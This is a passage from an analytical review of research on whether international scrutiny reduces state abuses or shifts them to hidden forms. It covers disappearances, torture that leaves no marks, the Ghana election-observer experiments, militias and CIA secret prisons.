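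*Best Evidence* (Lupu 2013) found a similar pattern while studying how domestic courts enforce treaties. Courts need evidence, and it is easier to prove that a government banned a trade union or newspaper than that it tortured someone in a cell. Lupu therefore expected that joining the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would improve civil liberties but not reduce physical integrity violations. The data mostly fit this prediction. Members did better on freedom of association, speech and religion, and no differently on killing, torture and political imprisonment, but they did worse on disappearances. Lupu tentatively suggested that governments that could no longer silence people by restricting speech and association had turned to disappearance, which is harsher but easier to hide.

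Lupu's finding on killings fits poorly with Payne and Abouharb's account. If joining the covenant made governments replace killings with disappearances, killings should fall among members, and in Lupu's data they don't. The two findings may still be partly compatible. Payne and Abouharb looked for governments that made this switch, while Lupu estimated the average change in each abuse across all members. A switch in a few countries might not show up in the average, particularly if killings rose in some of the others. But the switch would then be limited to those few countries rather than a general effect of joining.

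Strezhnev and colleagues tested Lupu's suggestion with a slightly larger sample of 2,155 country-years. They again found that members scored better on association, by 0.06 of a point on a scale from 0 to 2, and worse on disappearance, by 0.05. The gains in speech and religion were no longer significant. They then estimated how much of the change in disappearances could be a reaction to the improvement in association, as Lupu's theory requires. Assuming the treaty affected disappearances in no other way, the estimated reaction was in the expected direction but could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.177). It became significant only if they assumed that joining would otherwise have reduced disappearances by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a larger improvement than the treaty made in association. That assumption is hard to defend, because Lupu's theory implies that the treaty should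 do less about disappearance than about association. Strezhnev and colleagues concluded that members were probably just different from non-members to begin with.

### Studies in which criticism helps

James Franklin's 2008 analysis of seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995 found that criticism was followed by less repression, at least in the short run. Murdie and Davis write in openDemocracy that criticism from international groups worked where rights organisations were active inside the country, or where other governments and international bodies joined in. This can't be the full explanation, because Nigeria under Abacha had many foreign critics, but it may help explain why the average effect is so hard to find in a sample that mixes countries with and without strong local groups.

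Matthew Krain's 2012 study concerned a much worse class of abuse, genocides and mass political killings already under way. Krain argued that publicity should push perpetrators to reduce the killing to escape the spotlight and save their standing abroad. *Naming and shaming*, the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's review of the evidence on preventing atrocities, relies on Krain for the argument that criticism works by damaging reputations and leading perpetrators to expect worse consequences if they keep killing. It also notes that there is limited evidence about which factors make criticism effective. Even if criticism does shorten massacres, the finding carries over poorly to the disappearance of a single trade unionist, because a government that is killing tens of thousands of people can't easily continue in secret.

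More recent research has sought better evidence by studying criticism whose timing critics could not freely choose. One example is a ruling by the UN's Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that oversees the covenant. Victims can complain to the committee if their government has accepted its complaints procedure. Schoner followed 56 repressive countries that had accepted it, up to 2016. Of 463 complaints about torture, killing or disappearance in these countries, 398 ended in a ruling against the government and 14 in its favour. Rulings come about four years after the complaint on average, and governments can't reliably predict when, so a ruling is less likely than a press release to coincide with a crisis.

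In the year of a ruling against them, governments improved slightly on an overall measure of physical integrity. Complaints had no such effect when they were filed, lost or ruled inadmissible. The improvement came almost entirely from cases in which a lawyer or rights organisation represented the victim, as one would expect if publicity caused it, because these representatives can publicise a ruling. In Algeria the Collectif des Familles de Disparus, a group of relatives of people who vanished in the 1990s, has filed fifteen complaints. Its spokesperson, Nassera Dutour, told Schoner that the rulings angered the government because it was anxious about its image. But an Al Jazeera report that Schoner quotes counted 44 decisions on Algerian cases, none of which the authorities had carried out.

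Schoner's result is some evidence against substitution. The outcome combines several abuses into one score, so a government that simply replaced killing with disappearance should not have improved its total. A government that took up other abuses could still improve its total, but only if its gains outweighed them. The finding is also fragile, because when Schoner controlled for criticism from other sources, which shrank the sample, the effect was no longer significant in the models that compared each country with its own past.

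A lottery allows a stronger test. In 2008 the Human Rights Council began the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member in turn answers questions from the others about its human rights record. The council drew lots to decide the order, so whether a country came up early or late had nothing to do with how badly it was behaving. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used this to compare governments that were under review with those that were not. Review made governments more likely to release political prisoners and to prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to set up truth commissions, the official inquiries that collect testimony about what a state did. On a wide range of measures, it neither improved nor worsened governments' overall respect for human rights. The reforms were most common where courts placed the fewest limits on the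 executive, presumably because leaders with few constraints can order a release quickly.

Schmidt's finding on truth commissions is probably the best evidence of hiding in any of these studies, because chance decided who came under review. But governments seem to have hidden past crimes, by giving up a policy that might uncover them, with no measured change in the crimes they were still committing. The review may also be the wrong place to look for a switch. The two-tactic model predicts substitution only when scrutiny is uneven, and governments received an average of 150 recommendations at each review, on every sort of right. A government criticised for killings, torture and prisons at the same time has little reason to trade one abuse for another.

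### Which results conflict

The studies differ in what they treat as pressure and in what they measure afterwards, and part of the apparent disagreement comes from that.

| Study | Pressure on the government | What happened to killings | What happened to disappearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | Criticism of any kind by up to three sources | No fall, possibly a rise | Rose |
| DeMeritt and Conrad | UN criticism of particular abuses | Tended to fall when they were the abuse condemned | Among the abuses that could rise instead |
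| *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* | Joining the covenant | Fell in countries that switched | Rose in countries that switched |
| Lupu | Joining the covenant | No clear change | Rose |
| Schoner | UN ruling on a victim's complaint | Part of an overall score that improved slightly | Part of the same score |
| Schmidt | Review on a date fixed by lottery | Part of overall measures that did not change | Part of the same measures |

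Hafner-Burton used nearly the same data on Amnesty's criticism as Strezhnev and colleagues, but they reached different conclusions about whether political rights improved and terror grew because they chose different years and handled earlier scores differently. A result that depends on how many past years the analyst includes is a weak basis for telling campaigners that their work does harm. Lupu's finding on killings also conflicts with the switch that Payne and Abouharb describe, unless the switch is confined to a few countries.

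Fariss and Schnakenberg's finding that the four abuses nearly always occur together is mostly compatible with DeMeritt and Conrad's, because only DeMeritt and Conrad looked at changes after criticism. Similarly, people who smoke also tend to drink, but some of those who give up cigarettes may drink more. The finding that the abuses occur together does limit how far the switch can go. If criticised governments often replaced killing entirely with disappearance, there should be a fair number of countries with many disappearances and few killings, and Fariss and Schnakenberg's data show little sign of them.

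Murdie and Davis disagree with Hafner-Burton about whether criticism by rights groups helps, but their evidence covers different years and groups. Schoner's result is compatible with Murdie and Davis's, since in both cases local or legal allies relay the criticism. An official faces a different risk when he knows that a lawyer in the capital will read the ruling on the radio than when he knows only that a resolution was passed in Geneva.

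The evidence that governments switch from killing to disappearance is therefore weaker than the evidence for the broader claim that criticism of one abuse is sometimes followed by an increase in others. Two studies point directly to this switch, but both compare countries that came under pressure for reasons specific to each country. Nobody has yet found it with a design like Schmidt's, in which countries come under pressure by chance.

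Most of these comparisons also leave out governments that never began abuses because they feared exposure. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* points out that where the threat of exposure deters abuse, an observer sees a well-behaved government and little criticism, and may conclude that the criticism was unnecessary. Such a government can't be counted as one that stopped killing without switching to another abuse. The data also omit unreported disappearances, so some of the governments that switched most skilfully may appear to have improved.

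## How did torture come to leave fewer marks?

A government can also hide abuse by changing how it tortures people. Darius Rejali, an Iranian-American political scientist, spent twelve years tracing the origins of the last two centuries' torture techniques and concluded that monitoring had done most to change them. In *Torture and Democracy*, a talk about his book of the same name, Rejali (2008) says the change began in democracies, where police had to reckon with newspapers, judges and rights groups. Dictatorships changed too when human rights monitoring spread around the world in the 1960s, because they wanted American aid and knew that a bad record could stop Congress from approving it.

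Rejali adds that the dictatorships still have a far worse record on torture. His claim is only that torturers tend to use methods that leave few marks when someone is monitoring them.

### What a scar proves

People who say the police tortured them usually have no evidence except their scars, because the only witnesses are the police. In an interview with Harper's, *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy*, Rejali says that nobody finds a prisoner without marks credible, so the state can deny everything and send him home. Rejali (2002), in *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker*, writes that lawyers then have little to put before a judge, refugees plead with asylum boards without evidence, and even relatives begin to doubt. Some people whom police have shocked with stun weapons can't remember it. Rejali also quotes an officer who stopped a beating because scars would bring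 complaints from Amnesty International.

Like an unmarked body, the equipment may give an inspector no evidence of torture. An inspector who found straps and a bucket of water in an interrogation room would want to know why they were there, but a stun gun could be there for authorised police use.

Doctors can detect some of this torture. Medical researchers study each new device, and trained physicians learn to recognise traces that others miss. They have to see the victim before the traces fade, which is one reason for unannounced prison visits. Rejali reports that torturers have responded by killing doctors who document their work, which he takes as a sign that the doctors were finding evidence.

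### Rejali's evidence

No archive lists which police force used which technique, so Rejali read survivors' accounts by year and place and charted the techniques they describe. He bases most of his argument about timing on this chart. He estimates that nine countries used electrical torture before 1960 and that the number has doubled every decade since. Leg clamps, which break bones, have become less common, and nobody has recorded their use in more than forty years.

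The disappearance of leg clamps from the accounts is better evidence of a real change than the rise in electrical torture. Amnesty was founded only in 1961, so part of that rise may be a reporting effect, with campaigners finding in the 1970s what nobody had been looking for in the 1950s. Better monitoring can't explain why a bone-breaking device disappears, since more monitors should have found more broken legs.

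According to Rejali, the Gestapo and the Cheka, the early Soviet secret police, had no free press to worry about and didn't care whether they left marks. French colonial police faced a free press, as well as left-wing politicians and intellectuals who were apt to denounce torture, and in 1931 French police in Vietnam developed the standard form of electrical torture. In the United States, Britain and France, clean methods developed between 1920 and the middle of the century, as courts began to reject forced confessions.

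The Soviet state of the 1930s had little to fear from journalists and was usually careless about leaving marks on prisoners, but it avoided marking the defendants in its show trials. They had to repeat their confessions in public, apparently of their own free will, before an audience that included foreigners, and bruises would have suggested that the confessions were forced. The secret police therefore used a procedure known as the Conveyor, which combined isolation and lack of sleep with an unbroken relay of guards and interrogators. It produced a confession, usually false, within four to six weeks.

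If monitoring leads torturers to use methods that leave fewer marks, they should return to scarring methods when monitoring fails. Rejali says this happened in the former Communist bloc after the monitoring system fell apart. This may be his strongest evidence, because the effect disappeared when the supposed cause did. But the collapse of Communist rule also weakened governments' control over their police, which could have caused the return by itself.

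Reviewers disagreed about how much this proves. Gilmore (2008), in *Review of Darius Rejali's Torture and Democracy*, thought recent human rights reports confirmed the hypothesis. Reports of clean torture show that it is common, but not why torturers chose it. Tabak (2008), in a review also titled *Torture and Democracy*, found the argument compelling but thought it odd that such a large body of data had no statistical analysis.

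### Israeli interrogation, 1988 to 1994

Rejali's chart covers two centuries and much of the world. James Ron's *Varying Methods of State Violence* (1997) covers a single state over about six years, so it shows in much more detail what interrogators did before and after they came under pressure. Ron compared Palestinians interrogated early in the uprising that began in December 1987 with a second group, interrogated a few years later, whom he interviewed himself.

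| | Interrogated 1988–1990 (41 people) | Interrogated 1992–1994 (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Beaten | 40, all of them badly (98%) | 24 (67%) |
| Lost consciousness | 15 (37%) | 2 (6%) |
| Needed hospital treatment | 11 (27%) | 3 (8%) |
| Length of interrogation | About a week | Over thirty days |

As the beatings declined, interrogators made more use of sleep deprivation and of forcing prisoners to hold painful positions.

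Ron attributes the change to outside pressure. The uprising had drawn journalists, rights groups and foreign governments to the occupied territories, and they criticised what they found. The timing also counts against the alternative explanation that Israel simply wrote better rules. According to *Torture and Abuse in Interrogation*, by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, a state commission under Moshe Landau, a retired Supreme Court justice, had already told the security service in 1987 that it could use "psychological pressure" and a "moderate degree of physical pressure". The first group in Ron's comparison was interrogated after that, and 40 of the 41 were severely beaten, far more than we would expect if the Landau rules had been enough to end such beatings.

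The length of the interrogations is the most informative figure. An interrogator who only wanted answers would have little reason to take thirty days over what used to take seven. In the two-tactic model, the hidden method takes more resources, and here each prisoner took up at least four times as many days of cells, guards and questioning. A security service would accept this only if the quicker method had developed some other drawback, most likely criticism.

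The extra time could have other explanations. Early in the uprising the army was making mass arrests, and a service with crowded cells might have beaten people because it was in a hurry. By 1992 the uprising had lost much of its force. Rejali observes that states seldom change how they interrogate in the middle of a war, when officials are too frightened to give up any tool. He finds that they make such changes in calmer periods. Calm and criticism both came before the change in Israel, and Ron's comparison can't fully separate their effects.

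The samples are also small, and neither was random. People who agree to describe their interrogation to a researcher may have been treated worse than those who don't. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance between two random groups, but these groups may have differed in who they were, what Israel suspected them of and how interviewers found them. If the later group included more people suspected of serious offences, their interrogations would have been longer anyway. All the details come from the prisoners, who had reason to be angry and could not prove much of what they said. But it is hard to see why people inventing abuse in 1993 would have invented fewer beatings than people had reported in 1989.

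Israel defended its methods as regulated and medically supervised. This defence has some merit, since rules and doctors can prevent serious injuries, and these did become less common. But preventing injuries also prevents evidence that would embarrass a government. B'Tselem accuses medical staff of approving detainees for interrogation, treating their injuries and returning them to interrogators.

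The next change resembles substitution even more closely. In September 1999 Israel's High Court ruled that the security service had no legal power to use physical means in interrogation, and held unlawful the methods that petitioners had complained of, including shaking, painful binding, sleep deprivation and long periods with a sack over the head. Reports of torture fell. B'Tselem says that interrogators then avoided the methods the court had listed and relied instead on isolation and harsh conditions of detention, such as mouldy windowless cells, constant painful light, cold and bad food. Such conditions are hard to prove as torture because they also look like those of an ordinary bad prison. Some detainees still reported sleep deprivation and being tied to a chair for hours or days. The court had also accepted that interrogators who used force in a "ticking bomb" case might escape criminal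 responsibility. By B'Tselem's count, hundreds of complaints from 2001 onwards led to no criminal investigation of an interrogator.

### Voters and judges

In the Israeli case, courts were both a restraint on torture and a reason to hide it. Courtenay Conrad, who with Jacqueline DeMeritt studied governments that the UN had condemned for particular abuses, tested whether this holds more widely. The test needed different data because the torture score in Hafner-Burton's study, which rose after criticism, doesn't distinguish torture that leaves scars from sleep deprivation.

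Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018), in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, used a dataset of Amnesty's torture allegations that records whether the methods were scarring or clean. They expected elections and courts to have opposite effects on which methods governments use. Governments mostly torture people whom voters find threatening, such as criminal suspects and dissidents, so a leader who answers only to voters has little reason to conceal it. Judges are supposed to protect unpopular people too, so a leader who answers to them needs to be able to deny the torture, and clean methods make denial plausible.

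As expected, countries with contested elections had more scarring torture, and countries with powerful courts had more clean torture. Moore (2013), in *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?*, had reported from an earlier version of the research that free and fair elections went with less clean torture, and independent courts with less scarring torture. Neither institution was associated with less of both kinds.

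Amnesty doesn't hear of every case, so the statistical model treats each count of allegations as the true number of incidents multiplied by the share that Amnesty learns about. Ten allegations would mean twenty incidents if Amnesty learns of half of them, and a hundred if it learns of a tenth. The model estimates both the number of incidents and the share, which can vary between countries and years. This is better than taking allegations at face value, but nobody observes the missing incidents, so the correction depends on assumptions about what makes torture visible to Amnesty. Countries with powerful courts probably also have more lawyers and doctors who can document an injury without a scar. If the model doesn't fully account for that, it will overstate how much clean torture their governments use.

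Moore had expected elections to make no difference, and wrote in 2013 that he had not fully accepted the finding. He and Conrad tried to eliminate it by adding almost every control variable that four audiences suggested, but it persisted. A survey they ran with Sarah Croco during the 2012 American elections made the mechanism a little easier to believe. In one half of the sample, 23% thought that judges, police, soldiers or immigration officials should have the authority to whip a detainee. In the other half, whose list also included intelligence agencies, the figure was 29%. This suggests that a government could leave scars on some prisoners without losing many votes, though opinion in one country can't explain a pattern across many.

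The findings support Rejali's claim about judges but complicate his claim about democracy. They suggest that torturers leave fewer marks when someone with power looks out for the victim, which voters may not do. The findings don't show that governments switched methods, because they compare countries with strong and weak courts rather than tracking changes within each country. Conrad (2014), in *Why democracy doesn't always improve human rights*, notes that countries with effective courts are less repressive overall, so courts seem to reduce abuse as well as drive some of it out of sight. Torture seldom ends quickly once it has begun. From 1981 to 1999, more than 90% of the countries that used it in one year used it again in the next.

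### Other reasons to leave no marks

Torturers might prefer clean methods because they work better, but this explanation fits some methods better than others. It fits electricity poorly, since a shock can kill the prisoner or clench his jaw so that he can't talk, and Rejali argues that nobody who mainly wanted information would choose it. Sleep deprivation fits better. The Conveyor did yield confessions, and a false confession serves a show trial as well as a true one. But four to six weeks is slow, as were Israel's thirty days, and using such slow methods makes most sense if the interrogators also had to keep the prisoner looking unharmed.

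Imitation is a stronger rival explanation. Rejali himself calls torture a craft learned by apprenticeship, and he reports that until the 1980s virtually all the police forces that used electrical torture in interrogation were in former French colonies or had received extensive American training. If police forces were copying their neighbours, one would also expect a number that doubles every decade. Soldiers carried methods home as well. American troops learned a form of water torture in the Philippines, and police in the American South were using it between 1902 and 1920, long before anyone in Geneva or London was monitoring torture. Jon Burge, a Chicago police commander whose detectives coerced confessions from 1972 to 1994, was a Vietnam veteran, and the techniques alleged against his men had been familiar in the Mekong Delta in the 1960s.

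Copying explains where a method was available better than when police started using it. Police in Buenos Aires had an electrical device in the 1930s, but those in Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay did not adopt it until the 1970s. Human rights monitoring was growing by then, which fits Rejali's explanation. But those governments were also working with Argentina's in Operation Condor, which gave their police a new chance to learn from each other. Both explanations are probably partly right.

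Officials may also sincerely believe that clean methods are milder. Landau's word was "moderate", and Rex Applegate, an American writer on police weapons, described the electric shock baton as painful but relatively harmless. Alabama police used electric prods on civil rights marchers in 1963, and the press compared them to cattle prods. American police stopped using them for crowd control and went back to wooden batons, which bruise and break bones but, as Rejali remarks, attract less press coverage. Publicity here pushed police towards a method that leaves more marks, which fits the two-tactic model and shows that scrutiny does not always make violence cleaner.

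Not all clean methods spread, because a method has to be affordable as well as hard to prove. British interrogators in Northern Ireland hooded prisoners, played them a continuous hissing noise and made them stand against a wall for long periods. Rejali thinks they chose these methods because they feared outside scrutiny. Few other countries took up the noise technique, which requires special rooms, equipment and coordinated staff, whereas a stun gun is cheap and an amateur can use it.

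### Less injury, or only less evidence?

Fewer injuries are a gain for detainees. If the 36 people in Ron's later group had fared as the earlier group did, about thirteen would have lost consciousness and about ten would have needed a hospital. Instead, two lost consciousness and three needed a hospital. Rejali also finds clean torture hopeful because leaders who hide it must still fear what voters, courts or foreign donors would do if they knew. He compares documenting it to keeping a canary in a coal mine, because a return to scarring would be a sign that the fear had gone.

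One reason to call the change concealment is that thirty days of sleeplessness and forced positions is not obviously better than a week of beatings. Rejali points out that lack of sleep makes the joints ache and the whole body more sensitive to pain. Tabak writes that torturers and human rights advocates agree that torture without marks does no less damage. Its victims also have to live among people who doubt that it happened, with little chance of compensation or asylum. A government that faces fewer provable complaints may also feel free to torture more people. Ron's figures can't show whether this happened, because they cover only people Israel had already chosen to interrogate.

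Both answers can be true of the same prison. The gain in physical safety also seems to depend on the monitors staying. If Rejali is right about the former Communist bloc, a rights group that closed its office because it counted fewer broken bones would remove the reason interrogators had stopped breaking them.

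## Do abuses move to places, agents or methods that nobody is watching?

Two teams of researchers have randomly assigned election observers in Ghana, which nobody could do with monitors in Israeli prisons. Their experiments mainly concern displacement and provide the best evidence that people who cheat move away from whoever is watching them.

### Padding the voter register in Ghana

Two parties, the NDC and the NPP, dominate Ghana's elections. A party that wants to stuff ballot boxes first needs extra names on the register, because a suspiciously high turnout invites a court challenge. Extra names were easy to add in 2008 because Ghana had no national identity card that officials could use to check who people were. The Electoral Commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million, which took the provisional register above the estimated number of adults in the country.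 Some of the surplus was people who had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake, but observers also reported both parties busing people to registration centres.

Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, tested whether observers prevent this padding or only move it elsewhere. They worked with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), an alliance of Ghanaian civil society groups. They sorted 39 constituencies into groups of three with similar results at the previous parliamentary election, and randomly chose one from each group to receive observers. In those 13 constituencies, they randomly chose 77 of the 276 electoral areas, the small units in which people register, for visits. Observers arrived unannounced, stayed for an hour or two, and came back once or twice.

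The experiment needed two levels, registration centres and constituencies, because party agents can move false registrations from one centre to another. Suppose an observer at one centre causes agents to move fifty false registrations to an unobserved centre in the next village. A researcher who compared only the two centres would count the fifty twice, once as a fall and once as a rise, and would overstate what the observer had prevented. If the fifty went to another centre with an observer, the researcher could understate it instead. Constituencies without any observers provide a baseline that the displaced registrations are unlikely to affect.

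Registration grew by 25.7% on average between 2004 and 2008. In constituencies with observers, it grew 3.5 percentage points less in the areas observers were assigned to visit than in the other areas. But each observed area within 5 km of an unobserved one raised growth there by 2.7 points. Registration also grew 4.1 points less in areas of constituencies with observers than in areas elsewhere, perhaps because news of the observers spread, though this estimate is less certain (p = 0.086).

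These three effects add up differently from place to place. Compared with an area in a constituency without observers, an observed area with no other observed area nearby grew 7.6 points less, and an unobserved area with one observed neighbour grew 1.4 points less. By the same arithmetic, an unobserved area with two observed neighbours would have grown 1.3 points more.

Overall, Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. Observers at the same density across the country would have prevented about 87,000, in an election that the NDC won by fewer than 50,000 votes. Ichino and Schündeln warn that their constituencies were not a representative sample and that the effects might change on that scale. The evidence for a net reduction is also weaker than the evidence for displacement. When they left neighbouring areas out of the calculation,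 growth in observed areas was only 1.6 points lower than in unobserved ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates still imply that displacement cancelled only part of the reduction, so Zimmerman and Young overstate its effect in *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana* when they write that it negated the reduction.

Movement by party agents explains both the fall in registration where observers were present and the rise nearby. The agents could move even though the visits were unannounced, because they could warn one another once an observer had arrived. Observers do not seem to have made officials much stricter. In a later survey, about 60% of electoral officials in areas that had had an observer said that registrants had to show identification, against 56% in areas that had not. Nervous voters might have felt safer with an observer present, but that would have raised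 registration where the observer stood, not in the next village.

### Fraud and violence on polling day

Asunka, Brierley and colleagues also worked with CODEO at the 2012 election for *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (2017). They randomly assigned each of 60 constituencies to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of its polling stations, then chose the stations at random. The public learned where the observers were only when the polls opened. If parties move their cheating to unwatched stations, those stations should show more signs of fraud in heavily watched constituencies than in lightly watched ones.

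Both fraud and violence fell at the watched stations. In *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a summary of the experiment, Hanson reports that watched stations were about 60% less likely to have stuffed ballot boxes or more votes than registered voters. Asunka and colleagues conclude that where one party dominated, its activists used their local networks to move fraud to unwatched stations, while in competitive constituencies activists moved violence instead. Violence takes less organisation because a few men can frighten a queue anywhere, whereas adding votes to a count usually requires help from people inside the station.

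The evidence that violence moved is strong where observers covered half of stations and weak where they covered 80%. In competitive constituencies, the rate of intimidation at unwatched stations was 4% with 30% coverage, 30% with 50% coverage, and 10% with 80% coverage. If activists were simply avoiding observers, the rate should have been highest at 80% coverage, when they had the fewest places left to go. The rise from 4% to 10% is small enough to be due to chance. The 4% baseline also comes from only five constituencies, so a few more incidents there would have made the rise look much smaller.

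To find the net effect, Asunka and colleagues compared all stations, watched and unwatched, in constituencies with medium or heavy coverage to the unwatched stations in lightly covered constituencies. They used high turnout as a sign of fraud because invented votes inflate it.

| Change in percentage points | Half of stations watched | 80% of stations watched |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive constituencies: turnout | −9.5 (p = 0.07) | −9.2 (p = 0.08) |
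| Competitive constituencies: intimidation | +10.9 (p < 0.001) | +5.2 (p = 0.04) |
| One-party constituencies: turnout | −3.2 (p = 0.18) | +2.0 (p = 0.46) |
| One-party constituencies: intimidation | −9.7 (p = 0.008) | −12.4 (p = 0.001) |

Asunka and colleagues' estimates show that intimidation in competitive constituencies rose at both levels, which contradicts the statement in their appendix that more observers had no impact on total intimidation there. If activists had only moved violence from one station to another, the total would have stayed the same, so they may have replaced ballot stuffing with intimidation, which would be tactical substitution. A real fall in fraud is a more likely explanation for lower turnout than frightened voters staying at home, because Hanson reports that in competitive constituencies observers reduced ballot stuffing and excess votes even at stations they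 did not visit.

How much fraud moved to unwatched stations in one-party constituencies depends on the measure. Hanson, counting stuffed boxes and excess votes, calls the shift very large, but turnout changed little. As observer coverage increased, average turnout at unwatched stations went from 87% to 85% to 86%. The share of those stations with extreme turnout rose from 7% to 10% on the measure with the largest change, well within the margin of error. Across all constituencies, Hanson estimates that excess votes at unwatched stations rose by a modest 13% and concludes that observers reduced fraud overall.

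### Party agents are not governments

Because the observers' locations were chosen at random, the Ghana experiments come closer than any study of criticised governments to showing that scrutiny causes abuse to move. They are still only indirect evidence about those governments. CODEO's observers were Ghanaians watching rival parties, one of them in opposition, rather than foreigners judging a state. They were also present when someone might stuff a ballot box, while a UN resolution usually comes months after the killing it condemns.

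Moving is also easier for a party agent than for a government. An agent needs only a phone call and a short drive, and the added registrations declined with distance from an observed centre. A ministry would need far more to start making people disappear, so the experiments probably overstate how readily a government would move its abuses. On the other hand, the parties in 2012 had only a day to react, while a government under criticism has years. Ofosu (2023), a member of the 2012 team, notes that politicians elected under heavy observation may shift their cheating to the period before the next election.

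### Cheating before the observers arrive

Foreign observers miss much of an election. According to International IDEA's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, missions have an average of eighty observers on election day and spend 24 days in the country. A government that controls the police and the broadcasters can abuse that control in the months before the observers arrive.

Daxecker (2014), in *All Quiet on Election Day?*, looked for this shift in 301 rounds of voting in African elections from 1990 to 2009. She expected politicians to avoid beating opponents in front of foreign observers and to do it during the campaign instead. Violence before election day was indeed more common in elections with observers, but violence on election day was no different.

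If violence had moved from polling day to the campaign, it should have fallen on polling day. Daxecker had expected no change there, and polling day is often peaceful even after a violent campaign, so there may have been little violence to move. But in that case her results fit a simple increase before the vote as well as they fit a shift in timing. Another finding counts against the theory as an account of governments, which invite the missions and have the most to lose from a bad report. Where missions paid more attention to the campaign, the link between observers and violence was weaker only for violence by groups outside the state.

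Observers may also go where trouble is already likely. Kelley (2011), in *Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?*, found that monitors tend to attend elections that the opposition was already prone to boycott. Such elections are probably also more likely to turn violent. Von Borzyskowski (2014) argues that international organisations can influence violence by discouraging manipulation, and that the effect depends on the kind of support and the phase of the election.

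Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argued more broadly in 2012 that governments which can no longer stuff ballot boxes turn to methods that observers criticise less, such as bending the courts, the civil service and the press. The Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012) summarises their study of 944 elections between 1990 and 2007, which found that high-quality monitoring was followed by declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. This is tactical substitution, and it may leave citizens worse off, since a captured court does harm long after polling day.

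Armenia is their best example. After its 2003 elections, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe condemned widespread fraud in the voting and the count. Before the 2007 parliamentary elections, President Robert Kocharian and his allies encouraged biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them. Pro-government parties won, and the observers judged the election acceptable. The count improved and the campaign got worse, as the theory predicts, but the government might have tightened its hold on the media even without observers, as many others have.

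Selection is a problem here too, because a government that expects to weaken its courts may want a foreign endorsement first. The statistical link also can't show that the same officials stopped one practice to start the other.

Other studies suggest that displacement does not cancel the benefit of being watched. Kelley (2012), in *International Influences on Elections in New Multiparty States*, reports from her global study that monitored elections are of higher quality and more often remove the incumbent. Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino (2018), in *Tying Incumbents' Hands*, examined 580 elections in 108 countries and tried to correct for the fact that governments choose whether to invite observers. When observers were present, incumbents in dictatorships won by smaller margins and were more likely to lose. In democracies, observers made no difference. Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino accept that some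 rulers conceal their cheating or move it to unmonitored regions, but argue that doing so takes money and effort and works less well. This agrees with the two-tactic model, in which the hidden method always takes more resources to carry out. A smaller margin of victory does not prove that there was less abuse, though, because an incumbent can jail editors and still lose votes.

### Leaving violence to militias

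A government can also leave the violence to militias that do not officially work for it. Monitors then have to prove that the militias are linked to the state.

Kenya is the case most closely tied to foreign pressure. Western donors pushed President Daniel arap Moi to allow opposition parties, and the 1992 election took place largely because of that pressure. *Donor-Induced Democratization and the Privatization of State Violence in Kenya and Rwanda* (Roessler, 2005) argues that repression by the official security forces had become both costly and insufficient for African rulers who now faced legal rivals. In the Rift Valley, armed bands attacked communities thought to support the opposition. Human Rights Watch estimated in 1993 that they had killed about 1,500 people and driven some 300,000 from their homes. The government called the attacks ethnic clashes, but a parliamentary committee reported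 in 1992 that senior politicians had encouraged them.

Two facts weaken the case that Moi's allies used militias to escape blame. The attacks began in October 1991, about a month before donors suspended new aid, although donors had been pressing for some time. The attacks also had a clear electoral purpose, because voters who had fled could not easily vote. Donors may therefore have caused the violence by forcing an election, whether or not they would have noticed the same violence by police.

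If governments use militias to avoid accountability, informal ties between the two should be most common where a government answers to someone who would object. Political scientists compiled a global dataset and found more than 200 such ties, both inside and outside civil wars. Weak democracies and governments that received aid from democracies were especially likely to have them. The connection with aid was stronger where donors found it harder to monitor the government. That last result is the most persuasive, because using a militia to hide responsibility is pointless if the donor can tell that the government is responsible.

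Governments also have other reasons to use militias, whose members are cheap and know the area. A poor country with a weak army and a rebellion is likely to have both militias and foreign aid. Darfur, the best-known recent example, does not fit the theory well either. The Sudanese government armed the Janjaweed militias there from 2003 and denied controlling them, although it was a dictatorship already under American sanctions, with little Western development aid to lose. Its denials show that it cared about blame, but they are weak evidence that it chose militias to avoid blame, since a government short of reliable soldiers might have armed the same men and then denied controlling them.

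### Prisons in other countries

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held prisoners in secret in several foreign countries. These were forced disappearances because the United States refused to say where the prisoners were. The fullest account is by the US Senate's intelligence committee, which published a declassified summary of its report in December 2014. Its staff reviewed millions of pages of CIA records and counted 119 prisoners. The summary uses colours as code names for the prisons, but the European Court of Human Rights has found that Poland, Romania and Lithuania each hosted one.

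The CIA chose its detention sites partly to avoid oversight. When officials discussed where to hold Abu Zubaydah, the first prisoner in the programme, one objection to American military custody was that they would have to declare him to the Red Cross. The agency then moved prisoners at least three times because somebody had found out about them or was about to.

Late in 2002, the CIA learned that an American newspaper knew which country Abu Zubaydah was being held in. Officials persuaded the paper not to publish, but the agency closed the prison anyway. In 2003 it put several prisoners in its own buildings at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. It moved them out in 2004, while the Supreme Court was considering whether prisoners at the base could challenge their detention in American courts. That June, the court ruled that they could.

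On 2 November 2005, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had secret prisons in Eastern Europe, without naming the countries. According to the Senate committee, one host government gave the agency hours to close its site, and the CIA moved the remaining prisoners out soon afterwards. Another site closed in 2006 after local officials refused to admit a sick prisoner to hospital. By then the CIA was running out of places to hold prisoners. In September 2006 President George W. Bush admitted that the programme existed and transferred fourteen prisoners to military custody at Guantánamo. The CIA took in only one or two more prisoners and held nobody after the spring of 2008. The committee concluded that the programme had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, reduced cooperation from other countries and legal concerns.

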